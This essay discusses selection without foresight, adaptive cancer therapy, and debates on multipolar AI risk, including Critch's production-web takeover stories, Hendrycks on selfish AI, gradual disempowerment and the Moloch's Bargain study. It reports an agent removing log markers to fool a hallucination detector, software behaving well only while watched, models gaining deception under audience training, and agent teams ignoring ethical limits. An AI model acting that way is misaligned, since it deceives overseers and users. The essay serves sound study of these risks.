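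Suppose a population has form A of a protein, and that form B would be better and form C better still. A single mutation can turn A into B or into C, but not B into C. If B arises before C, it spreads, and C is out of reach. An agent that knew about C would have refused B. Now suppose that B is worse than A and the only route to C goes through B. Carriers of B leave fewer offspring and usually die out before C can arise. Mutations also don't become more likely when they would help. Elster compares them to misprints: breaking a typesetter's glasses will produce more of them, but not more of the ones that happen to correct the author's factual errors.

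Selection can favour a variant only for benefits that some carriers have already received, but those benefits need not be immediate. An oak grows for decades before it produces an acorn. Selection could favour this delay because earlier oaks went through the whole cycle, and those that grew tall before reproducing left more descendants.

Elster allows that evolution sometimes finds the best possible design. He says biologists may assume that no small change would improve a trait until someone shows otherwise, but they need specific evidence before claiming that no large change would. For people he reverses the burden of proof and expects an explanation when they fail to look ahead. This may be too generous to people, since Alchian used his nearsighted grasshopper, which could get stuck on top of one rock, to represent business owners.

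### Crossing a valley

In Wright's fitness landscape, a population on a low hill has to cross a valley to reach a higher one. Suppose an asexual organism has two genes. Organisms with the combination ab leave 1.0 offspring on average, those with Ab or aB leave 0.95, and those with AB leave 1.1. A population of ab organisms is on the lower hill, and either single mutation leads downhill.

Elster leaves out genetic drift, the effect of luck on which variants spread. Drift can carry a small population into the valley. Under standard theory, a single Ab mutant in a population of 10 has about a 6 percent chance of taking over despite its disadvantage. In a population of 100, the chance is about one in 200,000.

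Very large populations can cross the valley in another way. If each gene mutates once per million births, a population of a billion contains about 40,000 organisms with just one of the two mutations at any time, even though selection keeps removing them. One of these organisms produces an AB offspring about every 25 generations, and roughly one in six of the new AB lines survives its first few risky generations. AB should therefore start to spread within about 150 generations, though most of the population never enters the valley. In a population of a million, this would take about a thousand times as long.

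Changing conditions can also remove the valley for a while. If Ab leaves 1.05 offspring during a cold period, it takes over, and AB is then one step uphill. When the cold ends, the population may already be on the higher hill. Elster accepts that this happens, but calls it a matter of chance, not a general mechanism.

Crossing a fitness valley isn't evidence of foresight, because drift is just as likely to take a population into a valley with nothing better on the far side. To show foresight, someone would have to find that harmful changes spread more often when they make a later improvement possible.

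### Treating a tumour that can't plan

Some cancer researchers have tried to exploit selection's lack of foresight. Doctors usually give a drug at the highest dose a patient can tolerate until the tumour grows again. This kills the drug-sensitive cells, and the resistant ones multiply without competitors. Adaptive therapy stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. If resistance slows a cell's growth, the sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones during the break, and the drug works again when the doctor restarts it.

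Kateřina Staňková and colleagues argued in 2019 that only the physician can play rationally in the contest between physician and cancer, because cancer cells can't adapt to a treatment before the physician applies it. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* models this contest on an economic theory of markets in which one firm leads and others follow. The physician chooses doses for the sake of the patient's quality of life and can anticipate how the cells will evolve. The cells have no plan, and their numbers and traits change under selection.

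The best-known trial used abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer that blocks the production of testosterone. In the model that Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, fitted to their patients, a tumour can hold at most 10,000 units of cells, and each sensitive cell holds back resistant cells about six times as much as another resistant cell does. Resistant cells therefore decline when:

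resistant cells + 6 × sensitive cells > 10,000

Under continuous treatment, the sensitive cells fall to 1,000 units or fewer. While resistant cells are rare, this leaves the sum only a little over 6,000, so the resistant cells grow. If the doctor stops the drug and the sensitive cells recover to more than about 1,700 units, the resistant cells shrink. Stopping the drug is an indirect strategy in Elster's sense because it lets the tumour as a whole grow. A tumour that could plan would preserve its resistant cells for the next round of treatment, but in the model they decline during the break even though the drug will soon return.

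The doctor may not be planning either. *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* points out that a physician isn't a real player if someone has fixed the rules for stopping and restarting treatment beforehand. The abiraterone trial had such rules, so the foresight came from the people who designed the trial.

### What the trial found

The rules used PSA, a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the size of a prostate tumour. A patient took abiraterone until his PSA had fallen by more than half, stopped until it returned to its original level, and started again. *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results. Scans had shown the cancer progressing in only one of 11 patients, while it had progressed in 14 of 16 comparable patients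 who took the drug continuously.

The 2022 report covers 17 patients on adaptive therapy and the same comparison group of 16.

| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Average dose, relative to continuous treatment | 54 percent | 100 percent |
| Patients still in stable cycles | 4 | 0 |

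These differences are large, but nobody assigned the patients to the two groups at random. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that the 2017 paper gave no information about blood measurements that predict how patients on abiraterone will do, so the groups might have differed from the start. The 2017 paper also compared its patients with 546 men from an earlier trial. Its own patients had joined only after abiraterone had halved their PSA, while the 546 included men for whom the drug never worked. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a proper randomized trial had taken place.

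In their *Response to Mistry* (2021), Zhang and colleagues agreed that their controls were imperfect. They showed that the two small groups had similar tumour grades, PSA levels and sites of spread, but one measurement Mistry named was not routinely taken in the comparison group. The patients in that group had met the trial's entry requirements but chosen continuous treatment, and people who make different choices may differ in other ways.

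There are two more reasons for caution. A patient on adaptive therapy whose cancer grew on a scan during a break could restart the drug and stay in the trial, which may have lengthened the measured time to progression, though not survival. The 2022 report also gives a p-value below 0.001 for survival, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times. But it estimates that adaptive patients' risk of dying was 0.41 times that of the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.83, and an interval that wide usually corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01.

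Breaks in treatment don't always help. According to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*, earlier trials that switched hormone therapy on and off by a fixed schedule found little or no difference in how the cancer progressed. Zhang and colleagues explain that one of these trials began with eight months of continuous treatment, which killed nearly all the sensitive cells in their simulations. They think their own trial also often treated patients for too long, because doctors waited for scans before stopping the drug. This is plausible, but the figure of six in their model comes from fitting the same patients' results. Before the trial they had assumed about two, which implied that resistant cells would eventually take over.

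Zhang and colleagues dropped their plan for a randomized follow-up because doctors had begun to use abiraterone at an earlier stage of the disease. ANZadapt, a randomized trial with a target of 84 patients in Australia and New Zealand, compares adaptive with continuous use of abiraterone or a similar drug. ANZUP, the cancer trials group behind it, was still recruiting during the year covered by its *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), according to that report. Its *ANZadapt* page now lists the trial as in follow-up and gives no results.

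A similar trial for ovarian cancer was due to stop recruiting on 30 November 2026, according to Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy*. In mice, *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (2025) found that adjusting the dose to the tumour's response prolonged survival, and that resistant cells grew less well without the drug. These experiments support the principle, but its benefit to patients remains unproven.

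### Reacting and anticipating

Selection produces only reactive resistance, which spreads because a countermeasure is already in use, and not anticipatory resistance, which would spread because a countermeasure is coming. Resistant cells often exist before the first dose, which can make reactive resistance look anticipatory. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each to a virus that kills them. Many cultures had no survivors and a few had a great many, because a resistant mutant had happened to arise early in those few and had multiplied before the virus arrived. If contact with the virus had made the bacteria resistant, the number of survivors should have been similar in every culture. The mutants existed before the exposure, but the coming exposure had not caused them to spread.

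A planner can take advantage of selection's lack of foresight. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, and that one cell in a million resists drug X and, independently, one in a million resists drug Y. If a doctor gives X until it fails, about a thousand resistant cells survive and grow back to a billion. About a thousand of those resist Y, so Y eventually fails too. If the doctor gives both drugs at once, the expected number of cells that resist both is 0.001. In practice the advantage is smaller, because one mutation sometimes protects against several drugs, and patients may not tolerate both at once.

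The timing of a response can show whether someone is planning. If a government announces a minimum wage for garment workers that will start in two years, owners may buy machines, move abroad or lobby against the law before it takes effect. The higher wages can't bankrupt a firm before it has to pay them. So if the industry responds before the law takes effect, people have looked ahead, and we should ask who they are.

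Selection can prepare a population for dangers that recur. Certain desert plants, for example, produce seeds that don't all germinate in the same year, which protects them against future droughts. They do this because past droughts killed the offspring of plants whose seeds all germinated together. This may look like anticipation, but it depends on the danger having occurred before.

### Learning from past selection

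Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution can do more than retain what worked in the past. A good learner picks up the structure of old examples as well as memorizing them, and so does better on new ones. Watson and Szathmáry think selection can shape how organisms develop in a similar way, and so influence which new variants the organisms tend to produce.

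Suppose an animal would run faster with longer legs. If separate genes controlled the length of each leg, a mutation that lengthened only one would make the animal limp, so fitness would drop between short legs and long ones. If the same genes control all the legs, one mutation can lengthen them together. Past selection for matching legs can favour this shared control, which makes later mutations more likely to be useful.

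This is a good reply to Elster's comparison with misprints. Mutations in DNA may be random, but their effects on the body depend on how it develops, which also evolved. The reply also lends some support to Dennett's view that engineers differ from selection only in degree, since engineers rely heavily on habits that worked before. But evolution can learn only from conditions that past generations lived through, and what it has learned helps in new conditions only if they have a similar structure. For example, cancer cells may have inherited general ways of coping with poisons, but not a response timed to the next dose.

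### Planners inside a market

Markets are less blind than evolution because the people in them plan, and Elster takes his main examples of global maximization from economic life. An investor who gives up something now to have more of it later is using an indirect strategy. Patents are an example of waiting, because they slow the spread of existing inventions to encourage new ones.

However, the plans belong to particular people, not to the market. Suppose a garment maker could halve its costs with new machinery but would lose money for two years while workers learned to use it. A firm with savings or a patient lender can survive those years, but a firm without either may go bankrupt, and selection by current profit would then remove the firm with the better method. If rivals could copy the method for free as soon as it worked, even a rich firm might not pay for the trial. A market is therefore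 likely to cross a valley only if somebody can afford the loss and expects to keep enough of the gain. When nobody does, a government may change the incentives, for example by granting patents, but then the legislators have done the planning.

### Searching with a target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much faster a population can adapt if its members learn or search as well as undergoing selection. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. All individuals face the same conditions, so a lineage whose members all choose the same action eventually dies out. A lineage grows fastest if the share f of its members who choose an action equals the probability p that the action succeeds. If f differs from p, the lineage grows more slowly, and the formula for the lost growth is the same as the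 one for belief error in Blume and Easley's model of traders, with p as the true probability and f in place of the believed one.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the behavior that is now best, and the others lose about 8 percent of their possible growth per generation. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | How the badly adapted lineage changes | Generations until 99 percent of the loss is gone | If nobody starts with the best behaviour |
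|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It doesn't, but the well-adapted lineage gradually replaces it | 145 | The population never adapts |
| Lamarckian | Its members learn, close 10 percent of the gap in each generation and pass this on | 22 | It still adapts |
| Agent-directed | It also tries out a variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 | It still adapts |

With ten variants per generation instead of one, agent-directed evolution takes only 3.9 generations. But if learners closed only 5 percent of the gap per generation, Darwinian evolution would be faster in the long run, because learning makes the two lineages more alike and leaves less difference between them for selection to act on.

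The model leaves out much of what makes search difficult. It has no mutation, so Darwinian evolution fails in it unless someone starts with the best behaviour. The landscape has a single hill, and an outside evaluator always picks the best variant. Because the agent always keeps the variant that scores best now, it is a local maximizer in Elster's sense. It is fast because its variants always move in the right direction, not because it waits or accepts losses.

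Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches that target just as quickly as it would the right one, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. If the evaluator aims for 0.5 when the best value is 0.6, the agent's scores keep improving, but its real loss stops falling at 2 percent of growth per generation, down from 8 percent. If the evaluator aims for 0.3, the real loss rises to about 17 percent while the scores improve.

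Natural selection can still correct the population, because it depends on actual reproduction and not on the evaluator. But it works slowly when the target is nearly right. With a target of 0.5, the few individuals with the best behavior have only a 2 percent advantage and need roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. If the others had never searched, this would have taken about 115 generations.

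Lo and Zhao give a real example of a wrong target from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. The system's developers wanted to stop agents from making up results from tools they had not used, and used markers in the agents' logs to detect this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

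## Processes that persist whoever carries them out

A process can also reliably lead to a bad result when nobody has given it any target. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. ("Multipolar" means that several powerful AI systems or groups exist at once.) Some of his colleagues said the stories reminded them of Alexander's Moloch. Critch leaves out the demon but keeps the useful part of the personification, which is that we can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing who will bring it about.

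### A walk to a restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and different people may be in front at different times.

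Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, says a process is agent-agnostic if roles such as producer and consumer explain the important decisions better than facts about particular firms do. To understand such a process, we should ask whether a market has monopolies, unions or weak regulators before we ask what one company will do.

Critch adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person to leave. He suspects some dangers from AI are similar, so that correcting or shutting down a single company would not be enough, and might be harder than changing how all the companies deal with one another.

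A weakness of the example is that everyone in the group wants to eat. It shows that a group can do without any particular member, but not that a group can reliably reach an outcome none of its members wants. Pigou's drivers are a better example of the second point, since they all crowd onto the narrow road and gain nothing by it.

### The production web

In Critch's main story, software companies release programs that can manage a business. The programs gradually replace managers, and firms that don't use them fall behind. Highly automated firms then trade more and more with one another, until together they can make everything they need. They sell goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that they harm consumers. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people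 or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms are too well defended and too necessary to stop. They slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

Three variants change who does what, but people die out in all of them. In the first, the software replaces engineers before managers. In the second, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. The firms then move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax their rules or decline. The third variant begins with free software for automated bargaining and takes only a year or two.

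The variants illustrate robustness but are not evidence for it, because Critch chose the ending each time. A reviewer of the post also objected that nearly all the stories assume the economy makes whatever change is most efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to what the efficient ones do. Alchian had made a similar point, arguing that firms need only make a profit, not maximize it.

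### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch thinks a robust process probably has some kind of control loop that keeps it going. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure, which makes fast producers grow and slow ones shrink. Someone who knows about the loop can predict that machines will replace people in most jobs without knowing which jobs they will take over first.

This loop has no setting, unlike a thermostat. If one firm goes back to human managers, it loses customers to its rivals, and the automated share of the industry recovers. Differences in growth are enough to produce this correction, as in the replicator equation. But the loop corrects only firms that differ from the others. If a law made every firm wait for human approval, automation would lose much of its advantage, and the loop would not restore it.

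Other RAAPs don't involve selection. In Critch's "Flash War" story, two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks, and a false alarm sets off a war that kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether the system retaliates by itself or misleads officers who have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would help, but so would less distrust between the countries. Reducing distrust addresses what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call structural risk, which is danger that comes from the arrangements around actors rather than from one actor's error or malice. We therefore can't tell what keeps a process going just from knowing that it is a RAAP. Not all RAAPs are harmful, and Critch recommends learning from organizations whose routines keep dangerous operations safe.

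Critch declines to call these processes agents, because he expects that doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to anyway, he offers an informal definition. A RAAP that runs on a set of "host" agents is itself an agent if:

1. its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the hosts, and
2. it tends to keep working if someone interferes with one of them.

A company could meet the first condition by including its employees' work but not their family lives. But a traffic jam seems to meet both conditions. It involves how people drive but not why they are travelling, and it continues after any one car leaves. Critch was right not to rely on the definition, because it amounts to a weak version of the test of whether a process converges despite disturbance, and it doesn't require the process to represent anything or choose between actions.

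### Misaligned machines or a failed bargain

Commenters argued about the post at length. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, wrote that things go wrong in the stories for the usual reason, which is that the AI systems don't pursue their owners' goals. She accepted that having many AI systems could create further problems. Systems that faithfully serve different owners might harm one another's owners, as herders ruin a shared pasture, and safe systems might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. But she didn't find these problems in the stories. She also thought that people with well-aligned AI could use it to work out how to cooperate.

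Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked how the production web could have the goal of maximizing production if none of its participants had that goal. If every firm's software wants to benefit the shareholders, some particular decision must cause the shareholders to lose out, and the story doesn't specify which one. He agreed that competition pushes firms to produce and reinvest, but this doesn't determine what people eventually do with the proceeds. A firm that makes steel as cheaply as possible can still spend its profits on clean water. The machines in the story secure electricity for themselves, so he asked why loyal machines wouldn't work as hard to secure food and oxygen for their owners.

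Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that at first consults its board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to consult them less. The software warns that it will then serve them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop reducing consultation, but they fail to agree on a limit. On this account, the software is following instructions, and the boards' failure to bargain causes the harm. Critch regretted not calling it a bargaining failure more often in the post.

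He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, pointing out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning about small errors is fair, but errors compound like that only if each one does lasting damage and nobody corrects it.

Christiano was not persuaded. He considered it a central example of misalignment when software behaves well only while its owners are checking and knows that its other actions will lead to their deaths. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano (2021) tells a story that he calls similar to Critch's in many ways but presents as a failure of alignment.

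### Where they disagree

Part of this dispute is about words, since Critch was willing to call his firms misaligned. An example with invented numbers illustrates the rest. Two companies share a market worth $20 million a year. If only one of them drops its board meetings, it moves faster and takes $14 million, leaving $6 million for the other. Dropping the meetings also costs a company's owners $d million, because the unsupervised software does things they don't want.

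| | The other company keeps its meetings | The other company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A company that keeps its meetings gets | 10 | 6 |
| A company that drops its meetings gets | 14 − d | 10 − d |

If d is below 4, dropping the meetings is more profitable for a company regardless of what the other does. If d is 3, both drop them and each gets $7 million instead of $10 million. A board that brings the meetings back alone gets $6 million, so it soon drops them again. Replacing its members with equally profit-minded people changes nothing, so the outcome persists even though neither company wants it.

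So Critch is right that an outcome can be robust without anything pursuing it. But the size of the loss is d, which measures how badly the software serves its owners when they aren't watching. If better alignment reduces d to 0.1, both boards still drop their meetings but lose almost nothing, which supports Christiano and Kosoy. However, partial progress may be worse than none. If d is 5, each board keeps its meetings without any agreement, and reducing d from 5 to 3 lowers each company's income from $10 million to $7 million. This fits Critch's later point in the exchange that companies will use AI once it is reliable enough to keep them competitive, which may be well before it is reliable enough to keep everyone safe.

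The example also leaves out harm to other people. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. Software that perfectly served the share price would do this, and software that served one shareholder's real interests might still poison a different town. Critch's argument is stronger here, because such harm can occur even when everyone's software follows its instructions.

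Even so, a disaster on the scale of extinction would hurt every owner, so loyal software would have reason to warn them. Carl Shulman, another participant in the thread, argued that a few governments could then force everyone to slow down, just as they have avoided nuclear war. He conceded that this could fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers first. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single group or system.

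Christiano accepts that high production could be robust without anything pursuing it, so he and Critch disagree about whether the ruin of everyone involved could be too. Christiano doubts it, unless many systems disregard their owners, while Critch thinks repeated failures to bargain could be enough.

### Entities that only acquire

Critch had another argument for why competition might determine what happens to the proceeds. He said that entities that plan only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that also want something else, such as good relationships with their children. This resembles Blume and Easley's result that patient traders end up with the wealth. Christiano replied by asking how fast it would happen. He estimated that if the average saver reinvested 99 percent and you reinvested 95 percent, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy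 grew 10,000 times larger.

If everyone earns the same return and reinvests a fixed part of their income, the calculation is:

fraction of original share kept = G^(s/S − 1)

Here G is how many times larger the economy becomes, s is the share of your income that you reinvest, and S is the average share. The table uses Christiano's values, G = 10,000 and S = 99 percent.

| Part of income reinvested | Fraction of original share kept | Growth in own wealth |
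|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 69 percent | 6,900 times |
| 90 percent | 43 percent | 4,300 times |
| 50 percent | 1 percent | 105 times |
| 25 percent | 0.1 percent | 10 times |

By this formula, the loss at 95 percent is only about a third, so Christiano's estimate was generous to Critch. But people who kept saving at 25 percent, which Christiano gives as the present world savings rate, would keep almost none of their share, though they would be ten times richer than before. Whether that is enough depends on prices. If farmland became as expensive as the richest buyers could afford, people ten times richer than before still couldn't count on buying a meal. Christiano expects that a safe and comfortable life will cost so little by then that people can pay for it and still reinvest nearly everything. Critch agreed that the disadvantage is tiny in the long run, but thought that ignoring human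 values could give a larger advantage early on, when cautious groups might copy ruthless ones to keep up.

Critch then suggested that the parts of rival societies that maximize production would cooperate with one another and overwhelm the societies they came from, drawing on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily. Christiano asked why American and Chinese makers of the same product would do this. A firm that gives its methods away to foreign rivals does worse than one that sells them, so selection favours firms that look after their own profit over firms that serve production in general. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but any two firms might do that. His suggestion treats the production web as a single agent rather than a process that nobody directs, so it is open to the same objection as Land's picture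 of capital.

### What to change, and what would decide it

Critch connects each way of looking at the stories with a remedy. Someone who focuses on the agents will try to make sure all of them have strong preferences against harming or sidelining humanity, while someone who focuses on the process will try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, but admits that nobody has worked out what level of competitive pressure is tolerable.

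In the two-company example, alignment research lowers d, while the other remedy lowers the reward for speed. If d is 3 and a rule let the faster company win only $12 million of the market instead of $14 million, neither board would gain by dropping its meetings. An enforceable agreement to keep the meetings would have the same effect.

Changing the structure of a market can also work against this aim. tkgilbert says the most likely route to disaster is a kind of market failure that may call for new antitrust action against AI firms. But Critch cites antitrust law as one reason the boards can't agree to slow down. Breaking up a monopoly creates more rivals, which may increase the pressure to drop the meetings. A regulator would need to know whether the danger in a given industry comes from too little competition or too much.

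To find out which view fits a real industry, we could watch what happens when the companies or their AI systems change but the competitive pressure doesn't, or the reverse. Critch's view would gain support if a leading company became more cautious and its rivals took over its customers and carried on as before, especially if the same companies behaved better in countries where they gained less from moving fast. Evidence for Christiano's view would be a steady fall in harm as individual AI systems improved, with competition just as strong. The same question has come up again in the debate about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence little by little as AI takes over their work.

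Groups of AI agents already provide some evidence. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in either a business consultancy or a software team. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed their ethical guidelines less well. Agents that each worked on a small part of a task overlooked ethical limits on the task as a whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones. The difference remained when the researchers excluded cases in which an agent had refused the task.

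These results are evidence against the assumption that good agents automatically make a good team. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes from such work that alignment has to be established again at each level of organization.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also acknowledges that none of these studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Christiano could therefore say that the teams only magnified faults their members already had, and the badly behaved agents that Shen and colleagues found are consistent with this.

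The experiment also didn't test competitive pressure, because the agents in each team worked together. A closer test would have several teams compete for the same customers, and vary the reward for speed separately from how well each model behaves alone. If Critch is right, teams of the best-behaved models should still cut corners when the reward for speed is high, and stop when it is low. If Christiano is right, they should cut few corners that their owners would object to, however high the reward.

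## Which predictions about AI competition hold up

Until somebody runs such a test, forecasts about AI competition rest on general arguments and on how developers have behaved so far. The best-known arguments combine claims about selection with claims about incentives, which lead people and firms to do what they are rewarded for. Their wording sometimes implies that competition is an agent.

### Selection among AI systems

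*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, makes the most openly evolutionary case. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will vary because companies adapt them to different jobs, new ones will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some will spread more than others. He thinks natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He therefore expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish.

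In his illustration, one company tells its AI system never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The second system has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. Meanwhile, companies check their systems' work less and less, because months go by without a mistake and checking costs money. Companies that refuse to hand decisions over to AI lose business to those that do.

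Hendrycks is right that any resemblance between one generation of AI systems and the next is enough for selection to occur. But, as with firms, selection has little lasting effect if successors copy a trait badly. Copies of a single model are exact, which helps his case. However, developers retrain each new model and deliberately change how it behaves, so a trait that helped one model spread may be missing from the next.

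The step from selection to selfishness is even weaker. Belyaev's foxes also met Lewontin's conditions, but they became tame because Belyaev chose which of them would breed. Customers and developers choose which AI systems to copy, and Hendrycks's list of traits that would help a system spread starts with usefulness. The list also includes merely seeming useful and being hard to switch off. To conclude that the harmful traits will prevail, Hendrycks has to assume that buyers can't tell real usefulness from apparent usefulness, or that pressure from rivals stops them from caring. These assumptions are about incentives and information, and they don't follow from Lewontin's conditions.

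Hendrycks also cites the history of AI, in which he thinks competition eroded safety at each step. The chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned by playing against themselves, and language models picked up abilities that nobody had planned. But researchers would have wanted more effective methods even without rivals, so this history doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

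### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that changing incentives could leave people with less power even if no AI system plots against them. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, businesses will depend less on people both as workers and as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to keep its citizens content. Companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which may make them richer still. People might stay comfortable for a while as their share of decisions shrinks, or they might lose the competition for land and energy and struggle to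 meet basic needs.

One of the proposed mechanisms requires foresight. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they may stop training for it before AI can do the work, which makes the takeover more likely. Selection couldn't produce this response, because nobody has lost a job yet. A different claim does depend on selection, namely that those who resist competitive pressure will eventually be replaced by those who don't. This is plausible for firms, but states are few and rarely disappear, so the political part of the argument has to rest on what officials and voters gain.

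Kulveit and colleagues define alignment only as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, so they can call economies and states potentially "misaligned" without implying that these are agents with goals of their own.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in this scenario and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This assumption matters because the pressure to replace people depends on AI becoming better than them at one job after another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams made up of people and AI assistants. If such teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less well, people could lose influence before AI systems replace anyone.

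*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the real danger may be capitalism, and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who blames "the capitalist system" and not AI. In the same passage, Hinton predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers. That prediction is about agents whose decisions we can study, and it does not depend on the capitalist system wanting anything.

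### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested whether training language models to win customers, voters or attention makes them less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

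During training, the model wrote two versions of each message. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 members of the public, who commented on the versions and chose between them. In the simpler method, the model learned to write more messages like the winner. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. A third model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points.

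| Harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: gain | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 percent | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 percent |
| Disinformation in elections | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 percent | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 percent |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 3.0 | 26.7 → 29.9 percent | 4.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 percent |
| Disinformation on social media | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 percent | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 percent |
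| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 7.5 | 1.6 → 1.9 percent | 2.4 | 1.0 → 1.4 percent |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou tested only one of the gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

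The paper's best-known figures make the effect look larger and neater than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 percent is a gain in win rate, not sales, and comes from the simpler training method, while the 14 percent comes from text feedback. That 14 percent is the change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent in the table, or about three extra pitches among 1,024. The election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. The social media figures are correctly paired, and they include the most worrying result, a near tripling of Qwen's disinformation.

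It is also unclear how far deception helped the models win. With the simpler method, Qwen gained almost nothing in sales (0.08 points), yet its misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. Llama gained attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. In Sober's terms, the averages show selection of deceptive messages in most cases but not selection for deception, which would require that the messages won because they were deceptive. Comparing how often honest and deceptive messages about the same product won would help, as would training a model on messages picked at random.

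El and Zou chose audience approval as the training target, so the selection was deliberate, as it was in Belyaev's breeding. Both versions of each training message came from the same model, and no rival firm forced anyone to use that target. The simulation also had no fines for deceptive sales practices, which American law prohibits. The experiment is good evidence that a developer who rewards only approval can increase deception without intending to. It doesn't show whether competition drives developers to reward only approval, which would require evidence about what developers do.

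### What developers did in 2026

In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organizations that protect important software, because the model was skilled at hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought at the time that no existing safeguards were sufficient. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems detect requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked some harmless requests.

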